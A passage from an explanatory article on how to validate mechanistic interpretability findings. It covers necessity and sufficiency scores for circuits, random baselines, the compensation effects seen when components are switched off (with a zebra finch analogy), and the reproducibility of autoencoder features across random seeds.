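Two of the measures of causal validity, necessity and sufficiency, are easy to calculate. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. If its accuracy falls to 45% without a proposed circuit, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 45/90 = 0.5. If the circuit alone achieves 72%, its sufficiency is 72/90 = 0.8. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing these scores with those of random, equally large sets of components. They also want each study to report results on all five criteria, not just the favourable ones.

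They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to decide how high these numbers should be, and that measuring all five may require too many resources for large studies. They suggest baselines such as random directions and simple probes. A network with random weights would be a useful addition, since that comparison exposed the problem with automatic interpretability scores.

Hu and colleagues focus on which conclusions each kind of evidence can support, given that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. They separate questions that interpretability research often treats as one. Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Showing that a component affects the output doesn't reveal what the component does, and knowing what several components do doesn't explain how they work together.

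Experiments on zebra finches illustrate the second distinction. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' singing at once. Permanent damage to the same region also disrupted it, but the birds later recovered. The sudden change had disturbed other parts of the brain that could later function without the region. Language models can also compensate when researchers switch off an attention head, sometimes immediately, so the measured effect partly reflects how the rest of the model responds.

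Hu and colleagues also recommend checking which parts of an explanation stay the same when the network or the method changes. They cite a 2026 study of autoencoders trained from different random seeds. The individual features varied, but the larger subspaces they occupied were reproducible. If that holds generally, researchers should be more cautious about claims based on one named feature than about claims based on a group of related features.
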